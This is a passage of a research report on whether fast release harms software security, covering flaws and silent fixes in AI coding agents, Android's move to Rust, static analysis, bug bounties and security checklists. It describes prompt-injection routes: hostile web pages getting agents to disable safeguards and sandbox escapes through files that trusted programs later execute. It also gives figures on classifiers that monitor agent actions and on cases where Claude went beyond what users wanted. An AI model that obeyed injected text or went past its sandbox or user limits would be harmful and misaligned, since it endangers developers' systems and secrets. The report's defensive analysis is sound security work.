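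Guan reported the flaw through Anthropic's bug bounty on April 3, 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own security team had found and fixed the flaw before the report. The fix was in a public code repository on March 27 and went out in version 2.1.88 on March 31. Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90 and objects that Anthropic assigned no CVE number and did not mention the flaw in the release notes.

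Anthropic and Guan are mostly talking about different things. Anthropic's reply is about who found the flaw first, while Guan's complaint is that a company running an older version had no way of learning that its network filter could be bypassed. The reply doesn't address that problem. The repaired code was already public, so an attacker watching the repository could learn about the flaw, but a security manager relying on the release notes could not. This weakens any argument that an announcement would mainly have helped attackers because most users update automatically.

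Guan made a similar objection about an earlier flaw, in which a sandbox setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it. The flaw lasted from the sandbox's launch until November 26. It did get a CVE number, but for the software library behind the sandbox, which Guan says most Claude Code users don't know exists.

The lifetime of a vulnerability in an agent product can rarely be calculated, but the dates make it possible here. By Anthropic's account, the host-name flaw lasted 162 days. The fix took 158 days to appear in the code and 4 more to reach users. Anthropic was already releasing Claude Code very often, and a faster release schedule could have saved at most 4 days.

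OpenCode is a popular open-source coding agent made by the company Anomaly. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the firm Pillar Security privately told Anomaly in late August about a flaw that let a hostile tool server run code on a developer's Windows computer. Anomaly replied a month later that malicious tool servers were outside its threat model, the list of dangers a product tries to protect against. It still patched the flaw on September 28, without an advisory or a CVE number. Security scanners look for known identifiers, so they would not flag the old versions.

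Anomaly's position resembles that of OpenClaw's maintainers, who also reject reports that fall outside their written trust model. A vendor may well be right that its product was never meant to withstand a particular attack, but if it then changes the code to stop that attack, users of older versions would presumably want to know.

### Why fix counts cannot rank products

The two Backslash lists are not enough to tell whether Claude Code or Codex is more secure.

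| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Period | about 9 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Listed security fixes | more than 30 | 12 |
| Versions | at most 74 | 14 |
| Fixes per week | at least 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Fixes per version | at least 0.4 | 0.9 |

Claude Code had about twice as many security fixes per week as Codex, but about half as many per version. The figures for Claude Code are minimums because the list has "more than" 30 entries and some version numbers between 2.1.89 and 2.1.162 may never have been released. The list would still need to be twice as long to match Codex's rate per version.

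Neither rate is a good measure of security. A team that splits the same work into five times as many versions cuts its fixes per version to a fifth without changing anything else. The weekly rate, like any count of advisories, rises when detection improves as well as when developers make more mistakes.

The counts are also uncertain. Eleven of the Claude Code fixes seem to have come in a single release, 2.1.98, and without it the weekly rate falls to about two. Rapoport's 12 entries cover 18 pull requests, because some entries group related changes. If each pull request counted separately, Codex would have 2.6 fixes a week and 1.3 per version. One entry describes a better way of storing login details, which may not have fixed a vulnerability. Rapoport does not think the list shows that Codex is less secure than its rivals, and Pik says the same of Claude Code, whose release notes are unusually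 detailed.

Public bug trackers show a similar pattern. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) read 3,864 bug reports for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI that the vendors had closed by December 12, 2025, and sorted them by type. Of these, 66 (1.7%) were security bugs, and most of the rest were features that didn't work.

| | Bugs studied | Security bugs | Share |
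|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2,343 | 37 | 1.6% |
| Codex | 1,192 | 22 | 1.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 329 | 7 | 2.1% |

Differences this small could easily be chance. The 1.7% is also probably too low, because people who find a serious vulnerability usually report it privately. Closed bugs made up 49% of all issues in Codex's tracker, 24% in Claude Code's and 8% in Gemini CLI's, but this probably reflects differences in how each team labels and closes reports more than differences in the software. More usefully, over 60% of the bugs arose when the agent called a tool or ran a command, the steps that the permission checks have to control.

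### Mistakes that several vendors made

Rates may not be comparable, but it is still informative when separate companies make the same mistake.

Coding agents can install third-party plugins. Marketplaces pin each plugin to the exact version that was reviewed, so that its owner cannot swap in malicious code afterward. On September 17, 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install something else, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. AIR sells a vetted plugin marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

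The fix was to add a single comparison after the download. Anthropic and OpenAI had done this by the time AIR published. According to a news article by Constantin (2026), Microsoft had not fixed GitHub Copilot by September 21, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

On October 29, another research firm, Forever Security, published flaws in the built-in browsers of five AI developer tools: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Agents use these browsers to preview websites they are building or to read documentation. *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news report, explains that the flaws had a common cause. Each tool had given its browser abilities that an ordinary browser would never allow a web page, and a hostile page could use them. In several of the tools, the page could, among other things,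 read files on the developer's computer. *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) adds that a page could even get an agent to turn off its own safeguards. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but Cornelißen considers the technical details well documented.

The flaws in Codex and VS Code were still unfixed on the day of publication. OpenAI had been releasing about two stable versions of Codex a week in the spring, so it had many chances to deliver a fix if it had one. Frequent releases let a team deliver fixes quickly, but the team still has to decide which flaws to repair first.

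The built-in browsers are the best example so far of the danger of combining tools, because the problems came from letting web pages reach the agent's abilities.

Two other pieces of research also found problems across vendors. *Black Hat 2026* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) describes tests of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. The companies had shipped similar default settings for automated work, and similar problems followed. Anthropic released several patches before it assigned a CVE number. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* reports that one researcher, Ari Marzouk, spent six months on AI development tools and found over 30 flaws, with at least one in every product tested.

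Haste could explain the shared flaws about as well as a hard problem could, because all of these companies were adding features quickly and competing for the same developers. If some had been working slowly and still made the same mistakes, that would be good evidence that the mistakes were hard to avoid. The companies could also have copied each other's designs. The plugin flaw looks more like an oversight than a hard problem, since the repair was so small.

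### AI tools in the wider advisory data

Data on Python packages cover many more products, although few of them are commercial agents. PyPI, the main public archive of Python software, includes agent frameworks and programs for training, running and monitoring models. *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, written by Costa for Safety, a company that sells vulnerability data, analyzes 1,352 advisories for PyPI packages from January to June 2026. AI tools accounted for 16% of the advisories in January and 34% in June.

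One agent framework, PraisonAI, had 120 of the 347 AI advisories, and 38 of them appeared on a single day. Costa thinks somebody was auditing it systematically. Without PraisonAI, advisories for AI tools still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, spread over 20 projects, so one audit doesn't explain the increase. But researchers tend to look at whatever has recently become popular, so each of those projects could also have been audited on a smaller scale.

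The advisories for AI tools were also more severe, with 71% rated high or critical, against 45% for everything else. Roughly a third of the AI flaws were missing or broken permission checks, while the typical flaw in established web software was a failure to clean up text before displaying it. Costa reads this as a sign that AI projects released their interfaces before their access controls had caught up. Pik has the same idea, based on a different set of products. Alternatively, agents may have more flaws of this type at any pace of release, because they need many more decisions about access than a website does.

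All 120 advisories for PraisonAI and all 78 for Open WebUI, which has the most of any single package, list a version that fixes the problem, so these projects have been repairing what people report. Costa warns against treating the counts as a measure of danger, citing a PDF library with 26 advisories, none rated high or critical.

A fifth of the advisories for AI tools had no CVE number, twice the share for other packages. Together with the silent fixes in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, this suggests that CVE counts understate the number of flaws in AI products more than in other software.

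The flaws attackers choose to use are a better guide to harm. In the VulnCheck data, AI products had almost 6% of these flaws. CyberScoop reports that nearly a third were in content management systems, the programs that run many websites, 14% were in devices at the edge of company networks, and 9% were in operating systems. Attackers were therefore using about five times as many flaws in content management systems as in AI products. The 6% can't be compared with the 34% from PyPI, because the VulnCheck figure covers all software and the PyPI figure covers only Python packages. The VulnCheck data also include only attacks that somebody noticed, and theft through an agent acting with its owner's permissions may be hard to notice.

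### Did haste cause any of these flaws?

The accounts above mostly explain what was wrong with the code. The Codex developers whom Rapoport quotes describe a command that trusted a project's settings, or a connection that did not screen its requests. They don't say why nobody caught the problem earlier. Pik and Costa come closest to blaming speed, but both are outsiders inferring a cause from a list of flaws. OpenClaw's rushed security fixes are a clearer case of harm caused by haste, though the harm was mostly broken features.

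Vendors know more about their incidents than they publish. An account of an incident would be evidence of haste only if it identified a check that the team normally makes but skipped to meet a deadline, and showed that the check would have caught the flaw. "We were moving fast" is not enough, because a team that always moves fast can say so about every mistake, including those it would have made at any speed.

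There are at least three other explanations for the long lists of flaws in agents.

Vendors differ in what they disclose. Anthropic writes detailed release notes and OpenAI's link to the underlying code, while Anomaly fixed a flaw and published nothing about it. Disclosure surely explains part of the difference between Claude Code and Codex, but it can't explain why the flaws exist. If disclosure explained the whole difference, the products with the longest lists of flaws would be those with the most open vendors, and the lists would lengthen or shorten as vendors disclosed more or less.

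More people are looking for flaws in agents than a year ago, and one determined person can find many, as Marzouk did. If this attention were the main cause of a burst of reports, most of the reported flaws would have been in the product for some time. The sandbox flaws in Claude Code had indeed been there from the start. But most agents are so young that an old flaw and a recent one may have been introduced only months apart.

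Agents are also a new kind of product, and nobody has much experience of building them. A program that predicts what a shell will do with a piece of text will sometimes be wrong, however long its developers take. If inexperience is the main cause of the flaws, each type should become rarer as developers learn, even in a product that keeps growing quickly. Claude Code's guard against deletion failed twice in two months, and OpenClaw kept having new cases of flaws that its developers had already fixed. But the developers of both products were still judging commands by their text, so the repeated flaws could come from an unsuitable design that they had no time to replace, in which case speed would still be part of the cause.

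All four explanations could be true of the same product, and observing more advisories will not distinguish between them. A study could do better, and Codex would be a good subject because its code and the reasons for each change are public.

The researchers would first search every version with the same AI model, instructions and computing budget. Each version would then get the same amount of attention, and the results would not depend on what OpenAI chose to announce. The model would have to be one not trained on reports of the flaws, or it would find the famous ones too easily. Backslash has shown that a flaw's history can be checked directly, by installing several versions side by side and trying the same request on each. Doing this for every flaw would identify the first version that contained it, which is more precise than estimating the date from the age of the repaired lines.

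Next, the researchers would separate changes that add a feature from maintenance changes, and would mark the weeks just before a big launch. If new features are harder to get right, they should have more flaws than maintenance changes, but the timing of the maintenance shouldn't matter. If haste does harm, maintenance changes merged just before a launch should have more flaws per thousand lines than similar changes from a quiet week, possibly because reviewers have more work. However, a team may postpone its riskier maintenance until after the launch, which would make haste look harmless.

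OpenAI could remove that problem with an experiment that gives a random half of its non-urgent changes three more days of testing and review. Security fixes would be exempt, since delaying them would harm users. At the spring rate of 1.7 listed fixes a week, a year's changes would contain roughly 90 flaws, assuming that developers introduce flaws about as fast as they fix them. If the extra days removed a third of the flaws from the half that received them, that half would have about 30 flaws and the other about 45. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in twelve, so the experiment would probably have to run for about two years. A systematic search by a strong model would find flaws that never reach the release notes, and could shorten the experiment considerably.

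## Which practices have made conventional software both faster and safer?

Some makers of conventional software have changed how their developers work and measured the results, and in a few cases the safer method was also faster. Nobody has published such an experiment on an agent product. To qualify here, a practice must reduce the number of flaws that reach released software, or the time they last, without slowing the team down. Memory-safe languages and automatic checks during code review come closest. The evidence for fuzzing, bug bounties and security checklists is much weaker.

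### Memory-safe languages in Android

Programs in C and C++ manage memory directly, and a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data. The Rust language gives developers similar control, but its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects most code that contains such mistakes. Developers therefore have to fix most of these mistakes before anyone else sees the change.

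Google's Android team began moving new work to memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (Dark Reading, 2024) reports that the number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, so the share didn't fall only because other flaws became more common. Together, the counts and shares suggest that Android's other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114 over the same period. Rust prevents memory errors but does little about other flaws, including mistakes in permissions.

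Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, so it may seem odd that changing only the new code had such a large effect. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix those in old code. If flaws have an exponential distribution of lifetimes, as Alexopoulos and colleagues found, then:

flaws per line in code of age t = flaws per line in new code × e^(−t / average lifetime)

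If flaws last about 2.5 years on average, as Google has seen in Android and Chromium, five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the four-year average lifetime from Alexopoulos and colleagues, it has 3.4 times fewer. If developers stopped adding memory errors, about 14% of existing ones would remain after five years with the shorter lifetime and 30% with the longer one.

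Google also simulated a more gradual change, in which a program doubled in size every six years, flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, and developers took ten years to move new work to a safe language. Unsafe code kept growing, but the number of memory flaws fell sharply because more and more of that code was old. A team that rewrote its oldest code first would therefore be rewriting the code where flaws are rarest. Google mostly leaves that code alone and focuses on making Rust and C++ work together.

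As with OpenBSD, this works only if people keep searching the old code. A very large program can also have many flaws despite a low rate per line, as the AI searches of Firefox and Chrome showed in 2026. Android's improvement may not all be due to new languages, because Google was making its C++ code safer at the same time.

### Whether Rust is also faster

Google compared similarly sized Rust and C++ changes by Android developers. A rollback withdraws a change after it causes an unexpected problem.

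| Measure, 2025 | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before approval | about 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | about 25% less |
| Rollback rate, medium and large changes | about a quarter of the C++ rate |
| Memory flaws per million lines | 0.2, against about 1,000 historically in C and C++ |

The last row rests on a single flaw in about five million lines of Rust, in a component that reads images, which Google fixed before release. One flaw is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even allowing for chance, the rate is probably no higher than about 1.1 per million lines, some 900 times lower than the C++ figure. A bigger problem, as in the early Firefox study, is that the code is young, so people may not have found all its flaws. If they had found only one in ten so far, the true rate would be 2 per million lines, still 500 times lower than the C++ figure.

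Rust also lets developers switch off some of its protections in marked blocks of code, which Android needs for certain low-level work. These blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. At the historical C++ rate, they would contain about 200 memory flaws. Vander Stoep isn't sure why they have so few, but thinks it may be because reviewers examine them more closely and most of Rust's checks still apply inside them.

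*Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024), a Google post, put the rollback rate for Rust at less than half that for C++, and the later figure for medium and large changes is lower still. Because developers chose whether to use Rust, the difference could reflect unusually skilled early adopters whose changes would have gone smoothly in any language. Google limited the comparison to developers on the Android platform, many of whom write both languages, and found that Rust's rollback rate kept falling as more people took it up. If the advantage came only from skilled early adopters, it should have shrunk.

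The choice of components is harder to rule out as an explanation. A team is more likely to pick Rust for a new, separate part of the system and C++ for a change to tangled old code. Matching changes by size doesn't correct for this, because two 200-line changes can carry quite different risks. Google could get a better answer by comparing Rust and C++ changes that the same developers made to new components. Even so, Rust could be the less stable language only if the choice of work explained most of the fourfold difference in rollbacks. Google's measures also leave out any extra time spent writing Rust, because they start when a developer submits a change.

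### Warnings that arrive during code review

Rust's compiler warns developers while they are still working on the code. Facebook's experience with static analysis suggests that this timing matters a lot.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes two tools that Facebook's engineers built. Infer looks mainly for crashes and similar errors in the company's mobile apps and C++ server programs, and Zoncolan looks for security and privacy flaws in its website code. At first, Infer ran every night on the whole Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none.

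The team then set Infer to check each change when its author submitted it for review and to post its warnings as review comments. Developers now fixed more than 70% of the issues. The analysis and its false alarm rate hadn't changed, so better accuracy can't explain the difference. The team had already worked to bring that rate below an estimated 20%, though, and a tool that was usually wrong would presumably have failed in both settings.

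Facebook's developers gave two reasons. First, a report about an old problem forced them to stop their current work and recall code they might not have touched for months, whereas during review they already had the change in mind. Second, the nightly reports often reached the wrong person. The author of the faulty code might have left the company, and the recipient might not have been working on that part of the app. During review, the warning goes to the person who has just written the code.

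The comparison also changed the kind of problem reported. The nightly run listed problems already in the app, while during review Infer usually reports only those that the change would introduce. A developer may reasonably hesitate to alter old code that seems to work, but has little reason to leave a new mistake in an unfinished change. So some of the jump from near zero to 70% probably came from that difference, rather than from timing. Developers do sometimes fix old flaws from a list, as Mozilla's did with hundreds in April 2026.

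The tool also has to be fast to be useful in review. Infer takes about 15 minutes on an average change because it analyses each procedure separately, stores a short summary of what the procedure does, and rechecks only what the change affects. A full run on an app can take over an hour, and by then a developer may have moved on. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), warnings that arrive later go into a task list that can contain hundreds of items, where an important one can easily go unnoticed.

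The security results come from Zoncolan, which can analyse more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes. It follows data from untrusted sources, such as a visitor's input, to sensitive parts of the program. Over six months, it stopped 211 severe flaws during review and found another 122 in code that developers had already merged. Only about a third of its categories of warning ran during review, and they accounted for 63% of the severe flaws it caught. Zoncolan found 43% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, more than manual security reviews or reports from outside researchers. Facebook knew of about 11 flaws that the tool should have caught but missed.

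Facebook routed warnings according to their reliability. The most reliable categories appeared directly in the code review, with an explanation of how an attacker might use the flaw. Less certain ones went to a security engineer on duty, who could block the change and help its author fix it. The rest stayed on a list for security staff. This let the company tolerate more false alarms for dangerous flaws without overwhelming its developers.

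The evidence that these checks also made development faster is weaker. Facebook did not report release speed with and without them, and its account comes from the people who built the tools. The best evidence is the conversion of the Android app to run several tasks at once, a large change that risked errors when two tasks used the same data. Infer checked for these errors, and an engineer on the project said that without it the conversion "would not have been tenable". The app scrolled better after the conversion.

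These results are from 2019 or earlier and concern analysis tools with fixed rules. In 2026, Google extended the same idea to flaws that such rules may miss by using AI models to scan each Chrome change.

### Interfaces that are safe by default

A warning still leaves someone with a mistake to fix, whereas a safe-by-default interface prevents a certain kind of flaw in ordinary use.

The standard example is cross-site scripting, or XSS, in which an attacker gets a website to run a hostile script in another visitor's browser. It happens when a site displays text from a stranger without first making it harmless. If developers have to remember this step every time they display something, one of them will eventually forget. Facebook's XHP, a tool for building web pages, lets them build pages that are free of XSS by construction.

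Zoncolan's designers began with a list of severe security bugs from Facebook's past and asked how a tool could have caught each one. Most were no longer relevant because the programming language or a secure framework now prevented them. Google likewise describes its move to safe languages as extending an approach that has already eliminated XSS and other types of flaw.

Neither company reports how many XSS flaws it had before and after adopting these interfaces, so the size of the effect is unknown. The mechanism is convincing, and Android's figures show a similar one at work, but a framework protects only the code that uses it. In Costa's Python data from 2026, the typical flaw in established web software was still failure to clean up text before displaying it. Permission decisions are also harder to build into an interface than text handling, because almost no page needs to run a stranger's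 script, while whether someone may read a file depends on the person and the file.

Redesigning a product can have a similar effect. At the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest, an attacker combined two flaws to break into Firefox and escape its sandbox. Nobody escaped the sandbox in 2025, and Mozilla says it has verbal confirmation that recent changes to its design were the reason. Two contests are too few to measure an effect, but the explanation is specific and fits the failed attempts in the logs of Mozilla's later AI attacks.

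### Fuzzing and bug bounties

Continuous fuzzing, in which a company keeps running fuzzers on a program as developers change it, finds flaws, but this does not show that fewer flaws reach users or that developers save time. Google built many of the common fuzzing tools, yet it writes that teams need constant pressure to use them and fix what they find, so a lot of code goes untested. Flaws also turn up in code that has been fuzzed extensively. Alexopoulos and colleagues saw no sign that fuzzing had shortened the lifetimes of flaws in Linux by 2020.

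Fuzzing may still be worthwhile, since Linux might have been worse without it, but those results do not measure its benefit. A useful study would introduce fuzzing to similar components at different times and compare how many flaws reached users in each.

A bug bounty needn't delay releases, because the outsiders it pays do much of their work on versions that are already public. Its value depends on whether attackers would otherwise have found the same flaws. Rescorla argued in 2005 that if they almost never would, fixing a flaw would bring little benefit and might even draw attention to it.

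Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, using 25,358 security reports from Chromium and 6,066 from Firefox, up to September 2022. They checked which flaws more than one person had reported independently, as a sign of how easily an attacker might find them. They separated stable releases, which most people use, from development releases, which mainly testers use.

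| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported again by someone else | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Average days from report to fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |
| Outsiders who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |

About one in eleven flaws in stable releases had a second finder, so the chance that an attacker would find any given flaw is probably not negligible. The true rate of rediscovery may be higher, because nobody can report a flaw again once it is fixed, and some finders, especially attackers, don't report what they find. Rediscovery was more common in Chromium's stable releases than in its development releases, but the stable releases also had over six times as many reporters and a much longer wait for fixes. After considering these differences, Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws are harder to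 find in stable releases, probably because testers have already removed the easy ones.

Outsiders also found different flaws from the companies' own staff. Chromium's internal reports most often described reading or writing outside the intended area of memory, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory the program had already released. In Firefox, outsiders concentrated on the code that represents web pages, and staff on part of the JavaScript engine. This suggests that a bounty adds to what an internal team would find. But some of these flaws might have come to light a little later anyway, and the study does not compare these browsers with one that pays no bounties.

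The link to real attacks is weaker still. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of those reported by outsiders, and a larger share were highly severe. The researchers therefore suggest that companies change their rewards to encourage people to look for the kinds of flaws attackers use.

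The study also ends before the wave of worthless reports that led curl to drop its bounty, so bounties probably cost more to run now.

### Delivering fixes quickly

The rediscovery figures give a rough idea of how much fast repair helps. Atefi and colleagues fitted a curve to the reports. On that curve, the chance that someone else will report an unfixed flaw in a stable Chromium release is about 2% in the first week after the first report and under 0.5% in the twelfth. The weekly chances add up to about 10% over twelve weeks, roughly Chromium's average repair time. A team that fixed every such flaw in one week would avoid about four-fifths of these rediscoveries. This estimate assumes that attackers find flaws in the same pattern as people who report them, and it ignores the time users take to install the fix.

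Mozilla has shown that a large project can ship security fixes within a day. Its *Rapidly Leveling up Firefox Security* (2024) describes how the company fixed the two flaws from that year's Pwn2Own contest and released the update in under 21 hours, before any other browser maker had patched its own flaws from the contest. Firefox has more than 30 million lines of code and runs on six platforms in 90 languages, so people in many time zones had to test and approve the new version. At the 2025 contest, Mozilla released updates on the same day as the second attack.

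The contest favours a fast fix because Mozilla knows its date weeks ahead, plans the release calendar around it and has staff waiting. In data from Atefi and colleagues, fixes for stable Firefox releases took 74 days on average, although that average includes minor flaws that weren't urgent. The 21-hour fix shows how fast the release process can be when a flaw gets everyone's attention, but not that ordinary fixes are as quick or that fewer people were attacked as a result.

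The speed of a repair also depends on how the product reaches its users. Facebook could update its website several times a day, or immediately in an emergency, because the code ran on its own servers. It released new versions of its mobile apps weekly, and some people didn't download them. The company therefore focused its security tools on the server code, which handled privacy checks for both the website and the apps, and focused its crash prevention on the apps, where fixes arrived slowly. A team can reduce its risk by keeping the most sensitive decisions in code that it can update itself.

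The speed of AI-built attacks has since strengthened the case for quick delivery. But no study has yet compared the number of successful attacks on similar products that deliver fixes at different speeds.

### Why security checklists are hard to validate

Companies often can't measure outcomes, so they look at practices instead. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a free tool called Scorecard that rates a software project from 0 to 10 on each of 18 practices, such as requiring code review or using fuzzing, and combines the ratings into one score. If the practices work, projects with higher scores should have fewer vulnerabilities. Two studies of this had opposite results.

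| | Zahan and colleagues, 2022 | *Assumptions to Evidence*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 2,422 from the npm and PyPI archives | 146,951 from npm |
| Vulnerabilities counted | all that people had reported | those still open, including in borrowed libraries |
| Allowance for popularity, size and age | no | yes |
| Packages with higher scores had | more vulnerabilities | fewer vulnerabilities |

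*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) found that packages had half a reported vulnerability more for each extra point on their security-practice score. The score explained only about 4% of the variation, and models that used the separate practices explained at most 12%. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, so those with better practices may also have been better known, which attracts people looking for flaws. *DCI* (2026), a proposal for rating how far developers can trust open-source packages, cites the result and gives the same explanation.

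Another problem is that the sample includes only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, about one in 400 of those with scores. If good practices kept many packages free of vulnerabilities, that benefit would not appear in the data.

*Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) avoided some of these problems by covering far more packages and counting only vulnerabilities that were open when the researchers collected the scores. It also matched high-scoring packages with otherwise similar low-scoring ones, and the high-scoring packages had fewer open vulnerabilities. But one of Scorecard's 18 checks is whether a project has unfixed vulnerabilities, so part of this link may come from how the score is calculated.

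The paper's abstract and body also report different effect sizes. The abstract reports 5.2 fewer vulnerabilities and repairs to vulnerable libraries that are about 217 days faster. The matched comparison in the body reports 1.9 fewer vulnerabilities and repairs that are about 75 days slower. The researchers probably revised their analysis, but the result for repair speed is unreliable because its direction depends on the method.

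Packages with code review had more open vulnerabilities, even in the matched comparison. The researchers suggest that reviewers detect more flaws. This is plausible for reported flaws, but the count also includes flaws in the libraries a project uses, which reviewing the project's own code would be unlikely to reveal. Packages with code review also tended to have more contributors, and the matching may not have removed every difference between large, busy projects and small ones.

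Scorecard also checks whether a practice seems to exist, not how well people do it. In the 2022 version, a project got credit for fuzzing if it was on one fuzzing service's list, and for a security policy if it had a file with the right name. Pinning libraries stops new versions from arriving without review, but the check for it did not cover the files where npm and PyPI developers usually pin them. A team could quickly improve its score without making its code safer, or do careful work that the tool doesn't detect.

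Some practices are meant to find flaws, so they raise the number of known vulnerabilities when they work. In Veracode's *Quantifying the Probability of Flaws in Open Source*, projects with a security policy, fuzzing or code review had more known vulnerabilities. A security policy tells people how to report flaws, so it should lead to more reports. A score that combines such practices with ones that prevent flaws is hard to interpret.

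OpenSSF (2022) described how Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, trained a model on the checks to identify projects with known vulnerabilities, so that users could choose safer ones. But a model can do this well even if the vulnerable projects are the ones with good practices. In that case, it would be identifying popular, closely examined software, which users would be wrong to avoid.

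Of the practices Veracode analyzed, using a tool to keep a project's libraries up to date had the strongest link to vulnerabilities, and projects without such a tool were more likely to have unfixed ones. The link is unusually direct because projects often remove known flaws by updating a library. However, neglected projects probably also lack such tools, and installing one would not make an inactive maintainer review the updates it proposes.

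## Which practices have made agent products safer without slowing them?

No maker of an agent product seems to have published a multi-year count of flaws like the one for Android. Most of the available figures come from vendors and measure intermediate results, such as how many approval prompts a sandbox removes or how many dangerous commands an automated check stops. Only some have a comparison group. The best outside tests cover AI code review and the guidance given to coding agents.

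### Fewer approval prompts

An agent that asks for permission stops working until somebody answers, and the delay is worthwhile only if that person reads the request. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, describes "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" stop paying attention. Inside the sandbox, the agent runs commands without asking. The operating system stops those commands from changing files outside the project folder or connecting to servers the user has not approved. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with an open network connection could send out any secrets it can read, and an agent with free access to files could undo the network limit.

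In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts, which interrupt work, by 84%. Anthropic did not report how many harmful actions occurred with and without the sandbox.

Fewer permission prompts might also lead people to read the remaining ones more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from studies of Android phones that people often don't understand the permission requests they see. The best figures for coding agents are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after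 50 or more prompts.

Fewer prompts might therefore keep people closer to 17%, which is still poor. Most of the sandbox's benefit must come from the limits it enforces, because those work whether or not anyone reads the prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their employer's database. But Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. A sandbox can make those sessions safer even if it protects less well than a developer who reads each prompt carefully.

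### Ways around the sandbox

In July 2026, the firm Pillar Security showed that some agents could get past their sandboxes. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes seven flaws in Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Typically, hostile text misleads the agent into writing a file in the project folder, which its sandbox allows. A trusted program outside the sandbox later reads the file and acts on it with the user's full access. Cursor and OpenAI have released fixes. Google left two flaws in Antigravity unpatched because it considered them hard to exploit.

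Claude Code was not among the four, but one of its spring fixes closed a similar gap that let the agent write to files that run when the user next opens a terminal. Anthropic had written that the sandbox leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", which is too strong a claim for any agent that shares a folder with the user's other programs. A vendor can block writes to files that other programs treat as instructions, but its list of blocked files has to cover every program that might read the folder, including any the user installs later.

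Running the agent on the vendor's servers removes part of the problem because the user's other programs are not there, but the files may still cause harm once the user downloads them. Nobody has measured how often attackers use these routes, so it is hard to say how much they reduce the sandbox's benefit.

### Automated checks in place of prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI now both let a second model answer an agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version of this feature. The agent can read files and edit the project without a check, but most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. Text on a hostile page therefore can't reach the classifier directly,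 and neither can the agent's justifications for its plan.

A fast first pass errs on the side of blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second pass over the blocked actions cuts this to 0.4%, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share missed after both passes could be from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that the feature is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

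Few people seem to read that carefully. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic ran the study on its own product. Real developers probably catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, but they would have to catch more than six times as many to match the classifier.

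Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode. Business customers who adopted auto mode also opened about 25% more pull requests, but eager adopters may already have been busier developers.

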